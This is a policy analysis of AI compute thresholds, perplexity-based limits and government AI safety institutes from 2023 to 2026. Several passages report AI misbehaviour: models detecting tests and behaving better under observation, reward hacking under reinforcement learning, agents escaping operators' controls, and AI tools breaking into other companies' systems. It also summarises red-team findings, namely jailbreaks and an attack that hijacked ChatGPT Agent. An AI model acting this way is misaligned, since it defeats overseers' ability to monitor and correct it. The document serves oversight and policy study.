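Compute is also a rough guide to what a model can do. A model's "loss", its error when predicting text it has not seen before, falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Particular abilities are harder to forecast. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the ability to do arithmetic appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and versions trained with less compute than this could do almost none. Knowing a model's training compute therefore gives a regulator a good idea of how well it predicts text, but a much poorer idea of whether it could help someone build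 a weapon.

### How to estimate it

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs:

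6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is twelve times the European threshold of 10^25 but only 1.2 times the American threshold of 10^26. If the developer trained the model on a fifth less text, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the American rule would not apply.

The developer can check the answer against its hardware. If it has 20,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 8 × 10^18 a second and need about 174 days to finish the run, so the developer knows months ahead that it will cross the threshold.

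There is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The EU's AI Act also counts later work meant to make the model more capable before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^24 for this later work, its model exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though most estimates would put it below.

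### The American reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above it had to tell the federal government about training runs they were planning or carrying out, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry.

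The threshold was about five times the compute of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used its powers to require developers to report. In September, the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it when the administration ended. The government kept companies' reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many companies filed, what they disclosed, or whether any official acted on the reports.

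President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending a reporting duty that had lasted less than fifteen months. Four weeks later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that the research organisation Epoch AI puts above 10^26. xAI may already have had to report the training run, because the order covered work in progress, but the public never learned whether it did.

The Biden administration used the same figure in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls it issued in its last days. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that models trained with more than 10^26 operations would face a number of requirements under the framework. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A California law, SB 53, still uses the figure, as the earlier bill SB 1047 had.

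By the four tests, the federal duty was adopted and at least partly carried out, but it did not last. Congress had never voted for it, so a new president could end it alone. The public record can't show whether the duty reduced risk, but there is little reason to think it helped much, because it required companies to report test results without giving anyone the power to stop a model that did badly.

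### The European presumption

The AI Act was harder to undo because the European Parliament and the member states passed it as legislation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

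A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is above the threshold but does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Executive Order 14110 likewise let the Commerce Department revise its thresholds, but the AI Act gives regulators more ways to correct a mistake about a single model.

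In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines for applying these rules. They describe two ways of estimating compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data, much like the two calculations above. They treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. As a rule of thumb, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

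The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It would have delayed the Act's rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, but would not have changed the 10^25 threshold or the duties attached to it.

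Europe's is therefore the only one of these three rules that lasted long enough to be enforced. By December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. Even if the Act proves effective, the threshold will explain only part of its success, because it determines who has duties but not how demanding those duties are.

### How many models crossed the lines

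When negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, the Commission said it would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it, only four of which had been announced when negotiations ended. They came from twelve developers, including ByteDance, Huawei, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. All twelve are well-funded companies, so the threshold still did not reach universities, but it already covered many more developers than the Commission had described.

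The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will probably keep rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Even the low end would be three times the mid-2025 count.

Fewer models passed the higher threshold, 10^26, than the trend suggested. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 in March 2023, the largest run would have passed 10^26 by about spring 2024. No run did so until early 2025. Epoch AI's list has only two models with estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative.

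These counts are rougher than the phrase "objective and quantifiable" suggests. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it cannot confidently rule out another 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25. Where a company disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The company that owns the chips can easily measure compute, but a regulator has to rely on that company's figures or get access to its records.

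### Efficient and distilled models

The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, the gain between October 2023 and December 2026 would be about eighteenfold. A developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order by using about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold.

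DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how a capable model can fall below a compute threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens) gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025, when many people considered it close to the best American models.

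Stronger evidence came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed how much compute the company had used to train that year's Claude models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he said most of them used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), these included models that advanced the frontier. Grok-3, a much weaker model from early 2025, used more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. A rule based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold would therefore cover Grok-3 and miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

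The disclosure also undercuts an argument made a few days earlier by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who had been campaigning against a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said Anthropic wrote the bill. On 30 November, he argued that the cutoff was about 100 times below leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Some companies may well train at 10^27, but most of the 2026 Claude models are less than ten times above the cutoff, and raising it to 10^26 would exempt them. Sacks's prediction that a fixed threshold will eventually reach many start-ups is better supported, since the GovAI forecast implies much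 the same.

Distillation is another way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability without repeating the large model's training. The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which covers part of the compute behind a distilled model. It is much less clear whether the Act also counts the compute another company used to train the original model.

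Distillation is one of several advantages Chinese developers get from being slightly behind American companies. They can also adopt efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work, or train on the same kinds of exercises for less money. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

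Defenders of thresholds can cite that lag in their favor. If the first model with a new ability usually takes the most compute, a threshold will catch it, and governments will have some months to prepare before models trained with less compute can do the same. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes an argument of this kind. The argument held up reasonably well for DeepSeek, which followed larger American models. It is weaker if the leading company itself can stay below the threshold, as Anthropic could have for most of 2026 under a threshold of 10^26.

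### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Early thresholds also depended on the assumption that nearly all compute went to pretraining. Developers then began to use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, and to let models reason at length before answering. Both can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining.

Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 and Faisal report them, show the size of the effect by comparing each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lower loss means better prediction, and a higher score means a more capable finished model.

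| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored well below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

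A rule can account for reinforcement learning by counting the compute it uses, as the AI Act does in principle. Reasoning at run time is harder to cover. Letting a model do a hundred times as much work on a question may greatly improve the answer, but it doesn't change the model's training compute, so a training-compute threshold misses it however carefully officials define the threshold. Run-time reasoning also complicates outside estimates. Epoch AI gave no compute figures for o1 or o3 because their extra work at run time breaks the usual link between benchmark scores and training compute.

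Sastry and colleagues had already warned in 2024 about algorithmic progress and about narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. Governor Newsom raised a similar concern about small models when he vetoed SB 1047. To try to deal with this problem, Biden's order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one, but that required guessing in advance which specialised models would be dangerous.

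### The defence: a first filter

Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply to many of these criticisms that no serious proposal would judge a model by its compute alone. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and says lawmakers should include a way to update it. Under such a rule, models above the threshold are tested, and what happens next depends on the results.

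A filter can mistakenly flag a harmless model, in which case the developer wastes some money on tests, or miss a dangerous one, in which case nobody looks any further. The defence works well for the first mistake, so it is a reasonable answer to Sacks, provided that the tests are cheap for a company whose model turns out to be harmless. It doesn't answer the objections about efficiency, distillation and reasoning, which all concern the second mistake.

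Updating the threshold can't easily fix both mistakes, because they call for opposite changes. Lawmakers will want to raise it to spare smaller companies as more of them pass 10^25, but they should lower it as algorithms improve, to keep covering models with the same abilities. They could instead use a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run so far, which would keep the number of regulated companies fairly steady. But that threshold would rise whenever someone trained a larger model, so a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 could fall below it by 2028 without being any less dangerous.

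The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is the better remedy, but using it requires officials to know what unregulated models can do, which the threshold was supposed to help them find out. On the evidence so far, a threshold of 10^25 with this power is a defensible first filter for the models of 2026, but a threshold of 10^26 without it no longer is.

Compute might still be useful for measuring an activity instead of classifying a model. In November 2026, a four-person panel convened by Newsom recommended that California require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. One panel member, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Under the plan as Wiblin describes it in *California has a solid plan to stop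 rogue AI*, the state could also cap the compute that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. None of this is law. This approach would avoid some of the trouble with thresholds, since officials wouldn't have to infer a model's abilities from its training. They would still have to decide which work counts as AI research, and a more efficient system would get more done within the same cap.

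### From compute to perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested a different measure. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and promise not to pass each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limits could move as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. For the first limit, they think companies should have to show that they can still monitor their models.

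Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model that predicts text assigns a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is on average:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's figures are for loss, which it calls log-perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, meaning the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, a perplexity of 2.5. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is close to 2, but does not know what they will be.

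A limit on loss fixes one of the faults of a compute threshold. If a better algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the loss stays the same, so the limit would still apply. For this reason, a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered loss a much better guide than compute.

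However, it does not account for reinforcement learning or reasoning at run time, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A regulator who relied on this measure would have seen hardly any progress in the years when OpenAI's models learned to reason. Pretraining did not start to improve quickly again until GPT-5.3.

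Perplexity is also harder to compare between companies than compute is, because it depends on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. OpenAI reported results on its internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check the figures or test another model. Loss also has a floor above zero, because some of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, a small fall in loss may bring a large gain in ability, which makes it difficult to know how far apart to set the limits.

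The proposal lacks details an agreement would need. It did not define the safety milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki gave one example of a milestone, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI did give up something to make the proposal, since competitors can judge where it stands from its loss figures.

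Anthropic replied within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit. By the figures in the table above, a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with high loss may be capable too. He also thought that companies could game the measure once something depended on it.

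His more worrying point was that a cap might make AI less safe. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise a score by any means. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated tests found somewhat less misaligned behaviour in its larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak support for his point, and Kaplan cautioned that models have become better at detecting tests, so the lower scores may partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

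Kaplan agreed with OpenAI that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, because a model can then do more of its thinking internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. This is a reason to slow pretraining in particular. The two companies disagree about whether heavier reinforcement learning would be worse.

Kaplan would replace a single cap with a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to the dangers than compute or loss. But they lack the advantage that first attracted lawmakers to compute, because nobody can score a model before training it, and once it is trained, its developer may already be using it internally. According to Faisal, Anthropic's partial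 answer is Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training before using a frontier-advancing model for AI research.

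## Government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

Kaplan preferred testing finished models directly to capping their loss, but such tests are only as trustworthy as the people who run them. A company has an interest in passing its own tests, and Karnofsky admitted to feeling that pressure at Anthropic. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute that would run its own tests of frontier models. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, but people still call them safety institutes.

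### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

No British or American law requires companies to give an institute access to a model before release, so the institutes have to negotiate for it. The American institute, renamed CAISI in 2025, signs an agreement with each company that covers testing before and after release and joint research. CAISI says that developers frequently give it versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards.

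Testers want versions without safeguards because refusals hide what a model can do. If an ordinary model refuses all twenty of a tester's questions about growing a dangerous virus, the tester learns that the safeguards handle those questions, but not whether the model could have answered them. That will matter if someone later finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. The tester can find out by asking a version without safeguards, and can then attack the ordinary version to see how much work it takes to get the same answers.

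CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The two institutes have also tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. They examined its biology knowledge, hacking ability, and skill at software and AI development. To test hacking, the US institute gave o1 forty challenges from Cybench, the benchmark that Coefficient Giving lists among its successes. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best older model. This comparison shows roughly how much a new model adds to what attackers can already get. The estimate is a minimum, because the testers had little time and a patient attacker with better tools might get more out of the same model.

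The institute reports its findings to the developer, which then decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as planned. In the United States, experts from other agencies can also take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the testing can happen in classified facilities. CAISI, the American institute, describes its aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", and it cannot order a company to change or delay a model. Other parts of the American government can block a model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, but they use powers unrelated to the institute.

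### Two institutes and a network

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards and does not regulate companies. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first full year.

The American institute's budget has not grown since. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The British institute had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025, while the Associated Press calls the American one "tiny". The United States therefore has a much smaller testing body than Britain, even though it has most of the leading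 AI companies.

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced an international network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST reports that the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. The list is useful technical work, but it falls far short of the shared risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul.

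### The British institute

In February 2025, a few days after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. People who had backed the institute because they feared catastrophes lost little, since it would still work on the dangers they cared about. The institute also kept its research on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

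The institute released Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, in 2024. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests of more than thirty models. The testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But for biological misuse, the expert time this took rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This fits Karnofsky's claim that companies made real progress on jailbreaks, and the institute has no product to sell. These results can't show that the institute caused the improvement.

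The institute's access to models has also improved since the slow start after Bletchley. By June 2026, Anthropic was naming the institute among the groups that had attacked the safeguards of a new model, Claude Fable 5, in the weeks before its release.

### From AISI to CAISI

The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office.

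Raimondo had set up the institute without a statute, so a new commerce secretary could remake it. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation under the pretext of national security, and said that innovators would no longer face such limits. But he kept the testing of commercial models for national security risks and made the centre the industry's main contact in government.

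The new name came with a more competitive purpose. CAISI began testing Chinese models in 2025, starting with several from DeepSeek, and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. The result was convenient for the administration, but it is also relevant to safety because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

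CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of companies with agreements to five. By then it had completed more than forty evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes tests of models already in public use, so the number of pre-deployment evaluations is lower. CAISI said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, and that the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

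Later that month, CAISI removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why, as Quartz (2026) reports.

### Four days in charge

The agreements came during a chaotic spring for CAISI's leadership. In April 2026, the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run it. According to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. MeriTalk, also citing the *Post*, says the White House had only just realised he had worked there.

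An agency that tests frontier models needs people who know how companies build them, and most of those people have worked for one of a few companies. Excluding people who have worked for one of the leading developers further reduces the number of qualified candidates.

Chris Fall took over about a week later and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though an official told Axios that Fall was never meant to stay long. Arvind Raman, who had started as NIST's director three weeks earlier, became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November.

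No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary can close or rename it. A federal bill would put it into law, and a statute could give it a fixed mission, its own budget and some protection for its director. Its agreements with companies are voluntary on both sides, so a company can stop cooperating.

### Executive Order 14409

By mid-2026, the administration wanted more government testing of frontier models, but it gave another agency the leading role. An early draft of the order would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate models. The Next Web reports that Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May because the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

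He signed a much weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide how high a score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, makes the decision.
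3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals, before attackers have the model.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and public release may come later. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January, and a general release might follow in April. The order also states that none of this may be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit.

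Defining covered models by what they can do avoids most of the problems with compute thresholds. A model trained with little compute still counts if it is good at hacking, which matters now that most of Anthropic's models fall below 10^26 FLOP. But a developer can't know in advance whether its model will qualify, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials have chosen a sensible threshold.

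The order covers only hacking. The benchmark excludes biological weapons, which worried Amodei most in 2023, though CAISI still tests for them under its own agreements. The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is consulted on the design of the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult the department before designating a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI "a significant institutional choice" and warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary steps as compulsory.

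The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides whether each model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. An extra review would be awkward to fit into a 30-day window, but the proposal would fix a real weakness without making the tests public.

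### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it almost on time. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official confirmed its completion on 3 August. The next day, White House staff took invited companies through the framework. Days before the confirmation, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

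The administration decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that take part will see the details. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings and described them for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed-source, meaning that its developer does not release the weights. It must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither of these clearly.
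- During the 30-day review, the company limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- The government would rather see models that are nearly ready for release than early versions.

The limit on employees is strict because companies normally start using a new model for their own work, including AI research, well before release. Thirty days of restricted access would come close to the waiting period that Amodei has proposed for models that advance the frontier. But if companies hand over only nearly finished models, much of the internal use may already have happened.

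Leaving out open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a dangerous flaw. The strongest argument for the exemption is that the best open models are Chinese and their developers would not submit them anyway. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A review that covers only closed American models gives defenders a head start only until an open model catches up.

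The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September, and when Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on 13 October. Conner asked which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models. It makes sense to classify test questions, because a company could train its model on them and an enemy could learn from them, but those reasons don't apply to the rules on who reviews a model and for how long.

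By then the administration had moved on to another voluntary arrangement. In late September, after more reports of AI systems escaping control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" and announced a White House accord with them. He also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Trump has ordered officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

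On 3 December, the task force met accord signers SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Experts may therefore get the outside audits they ranked near the top in surveys, but the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. The Associated Press quotes Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asking what role government testing is supposed to play if companies also set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

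### Did a finding ever change a model?

The institutes' tests have led to fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, by combining two ordinary software flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI system. About half the time, they could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The same month, Anthropic wrote that the two institutes had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards as a result.

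These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to show that they cooperate. But the accounts are specific, and in them the companies admit faults they could have kept quiet about. Someone else, perhaps an attacker, might have found the same flaws later. But ChatGPT Agent was already on sale when CAISI found its flaws, so even this success does not show that testing before release caught what it should have.

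I know of no release that an institute's finding delayed. The two delays of June 2026 came about differently.

#### Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Testers from the American government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

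On 12 June, the government used export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that this was apparently the first use of those powers in such a case. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested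 the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The safety gain was probably small, if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. Weeks of voluntary testing had produced plenty of evidence about Fable, but nobody had agreed beforehand what result would justify blocking a model, so a narrow finding from another company was enough to take it off the market. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how hard they are to discover. Such a scale might have prevented the confusion. CAISI helped end it because its staff could examine the safeguards and the government would accept their opinion.

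Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair statutory process. OpenAI had gone further on the day Trump signed his order, calling for compulsory testing by CAISI before the most powerful models are released, according to The Decoder.

#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After showing the model to officials for about a month, OpenAI released it on 26 June to only around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Lutnick wanted every relevant part of government to test and approve it first. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the government had stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI expected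 a broad release within weeks.

This is closer to what the backers of safety institutes had in mind, since a government held back a powerful model while it finished its tests. But there is no sign that the tests had found anything wrong, and the pressure came from a cabinet secretary. In July, CNBC reported that a programme called Gold Eagle would require government approval of the lists of partners who get early access to such models. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases, but after what had happened to Fable 5, a company would be taking a risk by acting on that assurance.

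### What survived of the American institute

There is a good case that the US institute's function survived its changes of name. The number of companies it has agreements with rose from two to five under a president who had revoked the order behind his predecessor's AI policy. It still receives models without safeguards and works on biological and chemical weapons risks.

CAISSI even works on loss of control, which one might have expected this administration to drop first. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI agents that act against their operators' controls during training or testing. A safety institute under Biden could have published much the same document. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant,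 uninstructed actions that compromise those controls. OpenAI's incident of 20 September closely fits this definition. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their defences often, and to resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment.

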